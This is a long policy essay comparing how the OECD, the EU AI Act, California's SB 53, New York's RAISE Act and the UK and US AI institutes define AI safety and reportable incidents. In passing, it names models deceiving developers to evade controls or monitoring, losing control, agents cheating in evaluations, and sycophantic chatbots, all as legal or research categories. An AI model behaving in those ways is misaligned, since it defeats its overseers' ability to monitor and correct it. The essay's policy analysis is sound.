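| EU: incident reports on the largest general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |
| California: SB 53 | 1 January 2026 |
| EU: incident reports on high-risk systems | 2 August 2026, with doubtful effect |
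| EU: bans on intimate fakes and child abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| New York: RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 |
| EU: requirements for high-risk uses, such as courts and policing | 2 December 2027, moved from August 2026 |
| EU: requirements for high-risk products | 2 August 2028, moved from August 2027 |

The duty to report incidents, in the fourth row, has formally applied since August, but only to high-risk systems, and the EU has postponed the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk. A provider therefore has a strong argument that, until December 2027, it has no high-risk systems and nothing to report. The amendments don't directly resolve whether the duty applies before then.

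A system already on the market when the high-risk rules start will be exempt from them unless its developer significantly changes its design. But if public authorities are meant to use it, the provider and the authority have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

Most of the Act will not apply to some products, such as cars, because the EU regulates them through separate laws. The 2026 amendments added machinery to these products, and that would include the warehouse robot that hits a worker. The Commission has to write equivalent requirements, including incident reporting, into the machinery rules by August 2028.

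### California and New York draw the line at fifty people

California's governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, after vetoing a stricter bill the year before (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). New York's governor signed the final version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Both laws apply to *frontier models*, which they define as broadly trained, general-purpose models that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train.

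The laws share a definition of *catastrophic risk*. In the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), it is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do at least one of three things:

- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
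- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user.

An earlier version of California's bill set the figure at more than 100 deaths, according to the California State Assembly.

California's legislators said in their findings that they were concerned about "malicious uses and malfunctions", a phrase that would exclude harm from a working model used with good intentions. New York's version of the sentence omits the phrase, but this probably matters little because the definition the two laws share contains neither term. A model can help a terrorist make a weapon, or carry out a cyberattack on its user's orders, without malfunctioning, so both laws accept part of the wide definition of AI safety.

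They accept it only for disasters, though, and only for certain kinds of harm. Wrongful imprisonment, discrimination and loss of privacy could never qualify by themselves, even if they affected a million people, because they are not death, serious injury or property damage. Gradual disempowerment would also fail the test, because it involves no single incident.

#### A lower bar for loss of control

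Developers have to report *critical safety incidents*, and the amount of harm required depends on the cause.

| Reportable event | Least harm required |
|---|---|
| Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to the model's weights, the numbers that training sets | One death or bodily injury |
| Loss of control of the model | One death or bodily injury |
| The model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this | None, but it must show a materially higher catastrophic risk |
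| A catastrophic risk comes true in any other way | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion of property damage |

If a developer loses control of a model, it must report the incident even if only one person is injured. If the model stayed under control and did what somebody asked, the developer must report the harm only if more than 50 people die or are seriously injured, or if the property damage is enormous. There is a reasonable case for this difference, since a small loss of control may be an early sign of a much larger one. But it also means that developers don't have to report most harm from models that work correctly, although neither law explicitly excludes such harm.

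Suppose a chatbot that works as its developer intended contributes to one death a year for every million users. With 900 million users, it would contribute to 900 deaths a year, but each would involve a separate conversation, so no single incident would come near the threshold. An explosion that killed 51 people with the help of a model's bomb-making guide might qualify if the bomb was radiological, but not if it was an ordinary one, because the model would then have done none of the three things on the list.

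New York's first version defined reportable events more broadly. The bill that the State Senate considered in March 2025 required evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, but did not require that anyone had been hurt. Its list of events included a model acting on its own without a user's request, theft or escape of the model's weights, critical failure of the developer's controls, and unauthorised use. Developers would have had to report earlier, but still mostly about events involving a loss of control.

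#### What developers have to do

Under both laws, a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish and follow a safety framework. The framework explains how the company assesses catastrophic risks and decides whether to release a model. The company largely writes this specification itself, and the state can penalise it for departing from it. Developers also publish a report with each new frontier model, and the larger ones send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months.

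California gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) gives a developer 72 hours to report to a new office in the state's financial regulator. If people are in imminent danger, a developer in either state has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. Members of the public can also report incidents through a portal provided by Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*.

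Only the attorney general can enforce California's reporting rules, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation (McGuireWoods, 2025). That is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue for any company that qualifies as a large developer. New York can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The original limits were $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

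Neither law is meant to cover everything its state considers dangerous. California's legislators said they wanted to address the most advanced systems without burdening smaller companies, and that other models might need legislation later. New York's law explicitly leaves duties under other laws in place, so a family can still sue over a defective product. Counts of "critical safety incidents" are therefore a poor general measure of safety, because models working as designed could do a great deal of harm in a year with no reports.

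#### Pressure from the federal government

The White House issued an executive order against state AI laws shortly before New York's governor first signed the RAISE Act. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* explains that the order relies on Department of Justice lawsuits and cuts to federal broadband funding. A president can't repeal a state law by order, so the order's effect depends on how judges rule and how willing states are to lose the funding.

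Under New York's law, the state's new office can let developers meet a federal standard for reporting incidents instead of the state's, if the federal standard is at least roughly as strict. California has barred its cities and counties from adopting new rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

Both states also exclude risks from lawful activity of the federal government. The Minab strike would be hard to bring under either law, even though it killed far more than 50 people and the military's software included Claude. Humans reportedly approved the target, and nobody has shown that a model evaded control. Those two points would probably be enough to exclude the strike. The government would also say that its activity was lawful, though the UN mission's finding of a probable war crime puts that in dispute.

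### Four events under four texts

The table treats each event as if it had happened where the text applies, and treats New York's law as already in force.

| Event | OECD | EU AI Act | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fatal crash with no recorded fault | Covered | Doubtful: fits the definition, but cars are outside the reporting duty | Not covered: one death, no frontier model | Not covered, for the same reasons |
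| Biased court score | Doubtful: depends on whether the bias violates rights | Doubtful: same question, and the high-risk rules start in December 2027 | Not covered: wrong kind of harm, no frontier model | Not covered, for the same reasons |
| Chatbot linked to a suicide | Covered if it contributed to the death | Probably covered if it contributed | Doubtful: one death counts only with loss of control | Doubtful, for the same reason |
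| Gradual job loss | Doubtful: may harm "communities" | Not covered | Not covered: no single incident | Not covered, for the same reason |

The Tempe crash clearly meets the OECD's definition, because the use of an AI system led to a death and the definition doesn't require a fault. It fits the EU's definition of a serious incident almost as well, but the AI Act wouldn't require a company selling self-driving cars to report it. A test car like Uber's might be treated more strictly than a car on sale, because the 2026 amendments let EU countries permit road tests of AI in such products, on conditions that include reporting serious incidents. That duty would apply only in a country that had set up a scheme for these tests.

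For the COMPAS court score, the OECD and the EU both ask a legal question, whether it violated anyone's rights, rather than whether it failed. This is an improvement because a judge can answer it without deciding whether predictive value or equal error rates define a working score. The answer still isn't obvious, since unequal error rates are not automatically illegal discrimination. The EU's ban on predicting crime probably wouldn't apply, because it covers only predictions based solely on profiling or personality, and COMPAS also uses criminal records.

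The choice of definition has the most practical effect in the **chatbot** case. Makers of the most capable general-purpose models already have to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, under a separate duty from the one for high-risk systems. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists deadlines of 10 days for a death and 15 days for serious harm to mental or physical health. A reasonable suspicion that the chatbot caused the death is enough to require a report. If the chatbot manipulated a user or exploited a teenager's age, the original bans might also apply, though a prosecutor would have to show that it did more than flatter the user.

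In California and New York, whether the law covers a case like this depends on the meaning of "loss of control", which neither law defines. A lawyer could argue that a developer has lost control of a chatbot that encourages suicide against the developer's written rules. On that reading, one death is enough. The developer would answer that the chatbot was running normally and responding to its user, so the threshold is more than 50 people, and that the chatbot did none of the three listed things anyway. This is the old disagreement about what "as designed" means, but here it affects whether the developer has to report the death by a deadline. The developer's reading seems more natural, because the legislators were plainly thinking of models that escape human control.

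**Gradual job loss** fits none of the texts well. The OECD's "series of events" could describe ten years of job losses, and "communities" could describe the affected towns. But someone would still have to link the losses to particular AI systems, and lawful layoffs don't usually violate anyone's rights. The EU's definition covers lost wages only if an employer also broke a law protecting fundamental rights. In California, a report of a critical safety incident must include the date it happened, which nobody could give for a decade of slower hiring.

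## Government AI safety institutes and their changing remit

Britain and the United States both set up AI safety institutes in November 2023, and by June 2025 both had taken the word "safety" out of the name. The remit of these institutes determines which harms governments pay scientists to look for, and a minister can change it by giving a speech, without the vote needed to change a law.

### Two scopes at Bletchley Park

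The British government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Two months earlier the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, had urged it to define safety broadly. Davies and Birtwistle (2023), in *Seizing the ‘AI moment’*, listed four kinds of harm:

- accidental harm, from systems that fail or act in unanticipated ways, such as a self-driving car that crashes
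- misuse, such as using a chatbot to produce misinformation
- supply chain harm, from the making of AI, such as poor working conditions and damage to the environment
- structural harm, from AI changing social, political and economic systems, for example by concentrating a market in a few companies.

They rejected definitions based only on whether a system works reliably in a laboratory. But their own list omits the kind of harm caused by Starbucks' scheduling program. The program didn't fail, nobody used it maliciously, and one company's rota hardly changes an economic system. They clearly meant to include such harm, since they wanted a definition that covered "the full range".

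The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) defined AI safety broadly, covering deliberate and accidental harm, whether physical, psychological or economic, to anyone from one person to the whole world. But in the same document the government limited the summit's focus to misuse and loss of control, because it thought existing international bodies and domestic policy could deal better with misinformation, bias and job losses.

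The UK government's discussion paper *Frontier AI capabilities and risks*, published that October, grouped those subjects under the heading "societal harms". Some of them, such as disruption of the labour market, can occur without any malfunction. The paper also listed sycophancy as a way for chatbots to promote radical views, a year and a half before OpenAI withdrew its flattering update. Its discussion of loss of control described something close to gradual disempowerment, driven by competition.

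The government reasoned more narrowly about bias. It called discrimination by a model a kind of alignment problem, because the system behaves in ways its developers did not intend. That reasoning treats bias as a safety issue only when it departs from the developers' intentions, yet the developer of COMPAS, for example, defended its score as working properly.

Delegates spent part of the summit's first day on four roundtables about risk. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) reports that the roundtable on AI's integration into society found an "existential threat to democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness, and equality". Its summary of the roundtable on loss of control states that current models pose no existential risk. The two groups evidently used "existential" to mean different things.

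#### Too wide or too narrow?

Twenty-eight countries and the European Union signed the summit's declaration. Oxford academics then criticised its idea of safety for opposite reasons in the University of Oxford's *Oxford AI experts comment on the outcomes* (2023). John Tasioulas pointed out that the declaration covered human rights and the UN's development goals as well as threats to life. Fearnley and colleagues quote his remark about "all values" to argue against a very broad definition.

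His full comment is less hostile than the short quotation. He hoped that governments had come to see the focus on existential risk as too restrictive. He also wondered whether they had just wanted a neutral word that rival factions could accept, an idea he and his co-authors repeated in The Conversation's *Bletchley declaration*.

Brent Mittelstadt, of the Oxford Internet Institute, complained that the summit had defined safety too narrowly, around existential risk, cybersecurity and terrorism. He thought this definition ignored a decade of research on the harm existing systems do.

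The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) gives each of them some support. The signatories wrote that human rights, fairness, safety, privacy and the reduction of bias all need attention, which suggests that they saw safety as separate from fairness. They used "particular safety risks" to mean misuse and problems of control in the most capable models. Tasioulas was right that the declaration is broad, but it uses the word "safety" more narrowly than he implied.

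### What the institutes set out to do

Britain's institute began with a broader focus than the summit's. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) named four areas for its early tests of advanced models: abilities that could help attackers, societal impacts, the strength of safeguards, and loss of control. Societal impacts included psychological effects, loss of privacy, manipulation, biased outputs, systemic discrimination and effects on democracy. The institute would not regulate anyone or certify a model as safe.

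The government expected to do some of the work on societal impacts after a model's release, using records of incidents and of how people used it. This is important for harm from systems that work as designed. For example, testing the hospital's bedside camera before installation could not have shown that the nurses would cut their night rounds. The government also suggested research into the "diffuse and hard-to-measure effects" of bringing AI into society.

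There is evidence that the AI Safety Institute was serious about taking a broad view of safety. An official statement quoted in Civil Service World's *Government AI taskforce to become an institute* promised work on all the risks, from bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI. In a later progress report, the institute announced that Chris Summerfield, an Oxford neuroscientist, was joining to lead its work on societal impacts. Fearnley and colleagues name both the institute and the Ada Lovelace Institute as advocates of a wider idea of safety.

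The American institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. ANSI's *Commerce Department Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* (2024) describes the institute's remit as including risks to national security, public safety and individual rights. In November 2024 the U.S. Department of Commerce announced a national security taskforce in which the institute would test models with defence, energy and intelligence agencies.

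### The workplace inspector who also polices discrimination

By then some people in the field thought the term covered too much. In *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’*, Albergotti (2024) asked readers to imagine the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which protects American workers from physical harm, also having to prevent discrimination, retrain people who had lost their jobs, check every product for safety and cut carbon emissions. He argued that no single agency could do all that, and that the people who guard against biological weapons probably shouldn't also decide how diverse an image generator's pictures should be.

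He has a point about skills. Testing whether a model could help someone build a weapon takes secret knowledge that, as the British government noted, only governments have, while testing a score used in court for bias takes court records and an understanding of how judges use the score. Davies and Birtwistle had argued that much of the work overlaps, because testing before release and holding companies to account help against many kinds of harm. Their argument probably holds for the rules for companies, but less so for the skills of the scientists who run the tests.

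However, the comparison gives little reason to exclude harm from systems that work as designed. OSHA limits noise in factories, and a machine can deafen the person next to it while running perfectly. Albergotti's example is about which *kinds* of harm an agency should handle, and the agency in it handles a narrow list of harms whether or not a machine was broken. The example also concerns the division of labour more than the meaning of "safety", since a government can regard two things as safety problems and give them to different offices.

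Albergotti also reported that a panel of White House advisers had just discussed the scope of AI safety. One person who attended feared that putting content moderation and biological weapons under one name would make conservatives see the whole subject as "woke AI". Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for years that AI could kill everyone, wanted separate names for preventing extinction and for making bank loans fair. He guessed that researchers who study bias were widening the term to weaken work on extinction.

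Alondra Nelson, who had led the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, answered that the term had always been broad and that the British institute was the one trying to narrow it. Albergotti says "AI safety" had mostly been used by a small group worried about catastrophes. The 2016 agenda by Amodei and colleagues doesn't fit either account well, since it covered small accidents but not fairness or privacy.

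### Two institutes lose the word "safety"

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the Labour government elected the previous summer, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* states that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". It would concentrate on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and a new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office.

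Kyle gave his reasons in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*. He argued that the new name matched what most people would expect of such an institute, and that the institute's staff were scientists, not politicians who decide what counts as bias. He kept loss of control within the institute's scope, calling it potentially catastrophic.

He also insisted that the work wouldn't change. Ten days later, in a written statement to Parliament, *AI Security Institute* (2025), he described security as the priority the team had "always focussed on". Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, said much the same.

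This is hard to reconcile with the November 2023 document, which lists bias, discrimination and democracy among the subjects of the institute's first tests. Kyle and Hogarth may have been describing how staff actually spent their time rather than what the document planned. If so, the government had promised work on bias that the institute treated as marginal. The same conflict does not arise for freedom of speech, which was not among the four original areas.

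Michael Birtwistle, who co-wrote the Ada Lovelace Institute's 2023 appeal, said in The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* that he couldn't tell whether the government still planned to deal with the harms it was cutting from the institute's remit. Kyle (2025) partly addressed this in a letter to the chair of the parliamentary committee on science, citing a programme that supports new ways of reducing bias and his department's work on helping the economy adopt AI responsibly. He did not say that either would test the most capable models for bias, as the institute had planned to do.

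In June 2025, the US Commerce Department turned its AI safety institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In a statement quoted in ASME's *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security*, the department complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The center was to promote American innovation while keeping AI systems secure.

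Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) reports that President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". In October 2026 the center changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Researchers normally use that term only for AI that surpasses people at everything, but here it just means AI.

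### What ended, continued and began

The names changed more abruptly than the work did, as far as the institutes' own lists and publications show.

| | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Continued | Misuse, safeguards, loss of control, influence on people's views | Testing models before release, national security risks, joint tests with Britain |
| Began | A criminal misuse team | Published evaluations of Chinese models, tracking competition with China, opposing foreign regulation |
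| Left the stated remit | Bias and discrimination | Individual rights |

The AI Security Institute's current examples of its research include cyber misuse, safeguards, alignment, control and autonomy. They also include "human influence", which covers AI that changes people's views or reduces their autonomy, and "societal resilience", which covers coping with the spread of AI through critical sectors. Much of the old work on societal impacts therefore seems to have survived under other headings. The institute could study a chatbot that flatters its users or makes them dependent, but a biased court score would now be another body's responsibility.

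The American remit moved further. A presentation by NIST (2026) in March gave CAISI five aims: spreading AI through the economy, encouraging other countries to adopt American AI, tracking competition with China, supporting secure use, and protecting American systems from adversaries. Only the last two have much to do with preventing harm. The latest remit, in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, adds resistance to "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" and focuses the center on "demonstrable" risks to national security, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons.

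The words "national security", rather than "demonstrable", exclude most of the harms described earlier. The Broward County records were enough to demonstrate the racial gap in COMPAS's errors. It is much harder to demonstrate whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon, because nobody can run the full experiment.

The center still does a lot of testing. It has evaluated models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Z.ai, and its research blog covers AI agents that cheat in evaluations. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed in 2026 to let the center test their models before release, and the center renegotiated its earlier agreements with other developers to suit the commerce secretary's instructions, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026). More recently, NIST has published practices for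 handling incidents while training and testing models, and it is taking comments until 22 February 2027 on a draft about measuring *uplift*.

Uplift is the extra help a model gives someone, compared with existing tools. Britain's AI Safety Institute was already planning uplift studies before its name changed, with internet search as the comparison. Suppose 100 volunteers try a harmless stand-in for a dangerous laboratory task using only the internet, and 10 succeed. If 25 of another 100 succeed using both the internet and the model, the uplift is 15 percentage points. A more capable model would produce a higher and more worrying figure.

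The British and American governments have narrowed their AI safety institutes' work to fewer and more severe kinds of harm. Both institutes still study harm from systems that work as designed, not only harm from malfunctions.

### Did the wide definition cause the changes?

Albergotti's March 2024 warning that a broad idea of safety would draw the subject into party politics looks prescient, since both governments had dropped the word "safety" within 16 months. Kyle carefully separated his scientists from arguments about bias and free speech, and the Commerce Department complained of censorship. Both statements are what one would expect if the broad scope had become a political burden.

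But there are other explanations, and the evidence doesn't show which is right. Both countries had changed governments since founding their institutes, and both new governments wanted faster growth from AI. Computing's *UK's AI Safety Institute drops 'safety'* linked the British renaming to that policy and noted that Britain had declined that same week to sign a declaration on inclusive and ethical AI in Paris. Before the dispute, in October 2023, the previous British government had already limited the summit's agenda by leaving bias to other parts of government.

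The American case gives reason to doubt that a narrower definition of safety would have protected the institute. The institute had set up a national security taskforce months before the change and was still renamed. The Commerce Department objected to regulation as well as censorship, and a body concerned only with catastrophes might still have wanted rules for companies. Neither government has said publicly that a wide definition of safety harmed its institute.

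Some other governments still use the word "safety". Australia announced a new AI Safety Institute in November 2025, and Japan, Canada, Singapore and South Korea have kept the name for theirs. But in December 2025 the international network that connects these bodies, which Britain coordinates, replaced "AI Safety Institutes" in its title with "Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science".

The meaning of "safety" had been broadening for some time. Fearnley and Habli's *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* traces how the word has come to include both milder harms and new kinds of harm.

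### The international report keeps the wider scope

The Bletchley summit also led to the International AI Safety Report, written by a large group of experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The British government planned to run the report's secretariat from the new institute. The first edition appeared in January 2025, and the second, titled International AI Safety Report 2026, on 3 February 2026.

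Its three groups of risk (misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks) are close to those in the British discussion paper. The societal harms category is now called systemic risks, and the possibility that AI systems could escape human oversight now comes under malfunctions. The first edition also counted problems caused by badly specified objectives as malfunctions, which would include sycophancy that a chatbot's training rewarded.

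Harm from systems working as designed mostly falls under the other two headings. A model that helps a criminal is a case of misuse. The first edition's systemic risks included the effects of AI on jobs, dependence on a few suppliers, and the energy and water that large models consume, none of which requires a system to fail. The report therefore covers more causes and more kinds of harm than either institute's present remit.

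The International AI Safety Report can cover a broad range of harms more easily than an institute can, because it summarises existing research and makes no policy recommendations. It can give job losses a chapter without taking scientists away from tests for biological weapons. Even so, it no longer has the backing of every government that commissioned it, because the United States withheld its support from the 2026 edition.

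## Arguments for and against the wide definition

Governments changed what their institutes study without settling what AI safety is. The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue for a definition under which a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and deployment of AI systems.

The definition implicitly covers harm from systems working as designed, because it sets no condition on how the harm comes about. Research on giving Starbucks employees steadier hours and research on stopping a robot from misreading its sensors would both qualify. Because the definition includes development, it also covers harm to the poorly paid workers who label training data, which Habli's definition leaves out.

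### Two tests and two rivals

They use *conceptual engineering*, which means asking what a concept ought to cover, given what people need it for, instead of only recording how people use it. They think many AI safety researchers would accept their definition if asked, but often act as if a narrower one were true, for example by treating work on bias or privacy as marginal. They think a good definition should explain what the field's typical projects have in common, and that using it should help reduce the harm AI does.

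The wide definition can be compared with two rivals. One limits AI safety to catastrophic risks from future systems. The other treats the field as a branch of safety engineering, so a project belongs only if it uses that discipline's methods, such as identifying hazards and analysing risks.

The rival definitions, one based on catastrophe and the other on engineering, do poorly at explaining what the field has in common. Most technical safety research consists of experiments on existing models, and the results apply to small harms as well as large ones. A language model produces hate speech and instructions for making bombs because its training text contained both. A definition based on catastrophe would separate these two problems even though they share a cause. A definition based on engineering would exclude both theoretical work on whether intelligent machines would have reasons to seek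 power and proposals to license the largest models.

Neither rival definition restricts the cause of harm, so Harding and Kirk-Giannini never test a definition limited to failures. They do claim that any definition narrower than their own would do worse, and on the first test that seems right. Almost everyone in the field regards testing whether a model could help someone make a weapon as safety research, even though a model that gives accurate help is not malfunctioning. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early organisation in the field, justified its work by pointing to systems whose assigned objectives "don't fully capture our real objectives". Such a system does harm by pursuing the objective it was given. A definition limited to failures could cover both cases by counting every departure from the developers' intentions as a failure, but it would then exclude very little.

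### Questions that are not about harm

One possible objection to the wide definition is that it includes everything people dislike about AI. Harding and Kirk-Giannini answer that much ethical work on AI has little to do with preventing harm. Suppose a city lets an algorithm assign children to schools, and every child gets a good place. Parents can still ask who gave the algorithm that authority, which is a question of legitimacy. Other work seeks justice for people AI has already harmed, explains decisions to people because they deserve an explanation, or looks for new forms of political representation. Some of this work may also prevent harm, in which case it belongs to both AI ethics and AI safety.

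They find fairness harder to classify. In their view, AI safety research mostly assumes that an outcome is harmful and can be measured, so work that challenges those assumptions often falls outside the field. Research on reducing wrongful detentions based on COMPAS, a score that predicts reoffending, would count as AI safety. The debate over whether to judge the score by its predictive value or by equal error rates might not, even though nobody can correct unequal errors without first deciding which errors should be equal.

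Some critics object to safety as a frame for AI policy even when politicians define it broadly. In November 2023, US Vice President Kamala Harris called for attention to "the full spectrum of AI risk", including threats to individuals and communities. Chen (2023), in *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"*, complained that her speech still "firmly anchored policymaking" to the idea of safe AI. Harding and Kirk-Giannini's list of exclusions partly supports this worry, since a government focused only on safety could neglect legitimacy. But the worry is a reason to have other aims besides safety and gives no reason to exclude harm from working systems.

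### Would a broad label reduce harm?

For their second test, Harding and Kirk-Giannini imagine three research communities. The first ranks projects purely by how much harm they are expected to prevent, and sends experts to advise governments on the same basis. The second ranks projects only by how much catastrophic harm they are expected to prevent. The third considers all harm but accepts only engineering methods. They conclude that the first community would probably reduce harm the most, and that any other way of choosing priorities would probably do worse.

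Someone who picks the best projects from a whole list will do at least as well as someone who picks from half of it. But the example assumes a perfect ranking of projects, which a label doesn't provide. Harding and Kirk-Giannini acknowledge that a definition affects harm only indirectly, by influencing which projects get priority and which experts people listen to. So the argument depends on what people with limited money and knowledge would do with a broad label.

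Suppose a fund has $10 million to spend on two problems. Each million prevents 9 units of harm if spent on problem A and 5 if spent on problem B.

| How the fund chooses | Harm prevented |
|---|---|
| Broad label, perfect ranking | 90 |
| Broad label, can't compare, so splits the money evenly | 70 |
| Narrow label that covers only A | 90 |
| Narrow label that covers only B | 50 |

A broad fund that can't compare the problems does better than a badly chosen narrow fund but worse than a well-chosen one. In their comparison, Harding and Kirk-Giannini use only the top row for their own side.

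#### What ranking by harm would take

Experts can at least try to put different harms on one scale. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* collected judgements from more than 270 specialists, including staff of the British and Korean AI safety institutes, about how severe the harm from different risks might be. These judgements are useful, but a fund has to rank projects, and another million dollars might barely reduce a severe risk. According to one comment in the results, concentration of power is "difficult to reverse through technical interventions alone".

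The usual tests of AI models don't supply the missing numbers. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews 210 *benchmarks*, standard tests for comparing models. It defines AI safety in almost the same words as Harding and Kirk-Giannini, as work on preventing or mitigating harm. Yet only 36 of the benchmarks distinguish between more and less severe harm, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for their scale. Most report only how often a model passes.

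A pass rate also doesn't account for how often people make dangerous requests. In an example from Yu and colleagues, Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm and 95.1% of those involving hate or toxic language. They multiply the share it didn't refuse by how common such requests are in real conversations, which gives roughly one unrefused request in every 90,000 queries for self-harm and one in every 15,000 for hate or toxic language. The refusal rates are similar, but the estimated exposure differs by a factor of six. A fund would still need to know how much harm each answer does.

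Harm from working systems is even harder to rank this way. Of the 210 benchmarks, 170 test only for risks their designers had already defined, usually with fixed prompts or examples, so they would miss side effects like the slower 911 responses in Chicago.

#### Who would do the work

Researchers also can't move freely between problems. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, analysed 6,442 papers from twelve major conferences between 2020 and 2025. They divided the papers into "safety", which centred on powerful systems, deception and existential risk, and "ethics", which centred on bias and other present harms. About 83% of collaborations stayed within one group. With equal-sized groups and randomly chosen partners, the figure would be about half. Links between the groups depended heavily on a few people, and removing even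 a small number of them from the network separated the groups much further.

This evidence supports both sides. The two groups may have different skills, in which case a common name won't give an expert on court records the skills to study deceptive models. But the gap may also persist partly because the groups attend different events and apply to different funders. Harding and Kirk-Giannini want shared conferences, which would cost little to try, and shared journals. They also want companies to stop separating "ethics" and "safety" teams, and funders to stop requiring applicants to mention catastrophe.

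There is also a good argument for the wide definition that doesn't need a perfect ranking. If AI safety meant only future catastrophes, two teams could run nearly the same experiments on a current model, and only the team that claimed its results would apply to future systems could call its work safety research. The people most likely to make that claim already accept the catastrophic definition. Whether work counted as safety research would therefore depend on how a team framed it in the introduction, regardless of the experiments' value.

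But their imagined communities contain no politicians, so the comparison leaves out the political downside that Albergotti warned of. Mike Solana, a vice president at the investment firm Founders Fund, told him that putting extinction and the diversity of generated pictures under one name was a "purposeful confusion of terms".

### Each side fears losing attention to the other

People who focus on catastrophe do so because of how much humanity could lose. Richard Ngo, who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, fears that humanity could become "only Earth's second most powerful 'species'" and lose the ability to create a worthwhile future. In 2023, leading AI scientists and company executives signed a statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority" and compared it to preventing pandemics and nuclear war.

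Harding and Kirk-Giannini quote Ngo as someone who rejects their definition. But Ngo was writing about "AGI safety", which could be a specialised part of AI safety, as aviation safety is a part of safety in general. They consider this reading but dismiss it on fairly weak evidence. Many people who work only on extinction risk may not object to a broad field, as long as their own part gets enough money.

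*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) defends attention to extinction with a general rule of risk management: the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Safety engineers who multiply likelihood by severity would agree, since on this measure a one in 10,000 chance of killing eight billion people is equivalent to 800,000 deaths. A project that reduced that chance by a hundredth of its size would be equivalent to saving 8,000 lives, but nobody could check whether it had achieved that reduction.

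One objection to the wide definition is that catastrophic risks would lose priority. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that work on these risks would lose only its *automatic* priority. If it prevents more harm than other work, a community that ranks by harm will still choose it, and if it doesn't, giving it priority was a mistake. This reply is correct for their ideal community but less reassuring for a real fund. They acknowledge that researchers can more easily carry out and assess work on existing systems, so a cautious fund would tend to prefer work on present harms because it could show results. They also suspect that work on catastrophes will turn out not to have more merit, but they offer no estimates, so someone who fears extinction has little reason to trust their ranking.

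A fund could accept the wide definition and still reserve half its money for catastrophes, just as a health service can count both flu and rare diseases as illnesses and have a separate budget for the rare ones.

#### Does talk of extinction distract people?

Others have the opposite fear, that talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI already does. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* asks in reply why people shouldn't care about both.

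*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this fear on 10,800 people in three online experiments, two in the United States and one split between the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about present harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines as if for the *New York Times* to keep the style consistent. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely those outcomes were and how much they would matter.

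The headlines about existential threats made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They didn't consistently reduce concern about present harms, which people in every group rated as more likely than existential ones. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential threats rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, as the critics would predict, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. In the third and largest experiment, their rating was 0.11 points higher, which was also not significant. A rough calculation from that experiment's published figures suggests that a drop of more than about 0.2 points is unlikely.

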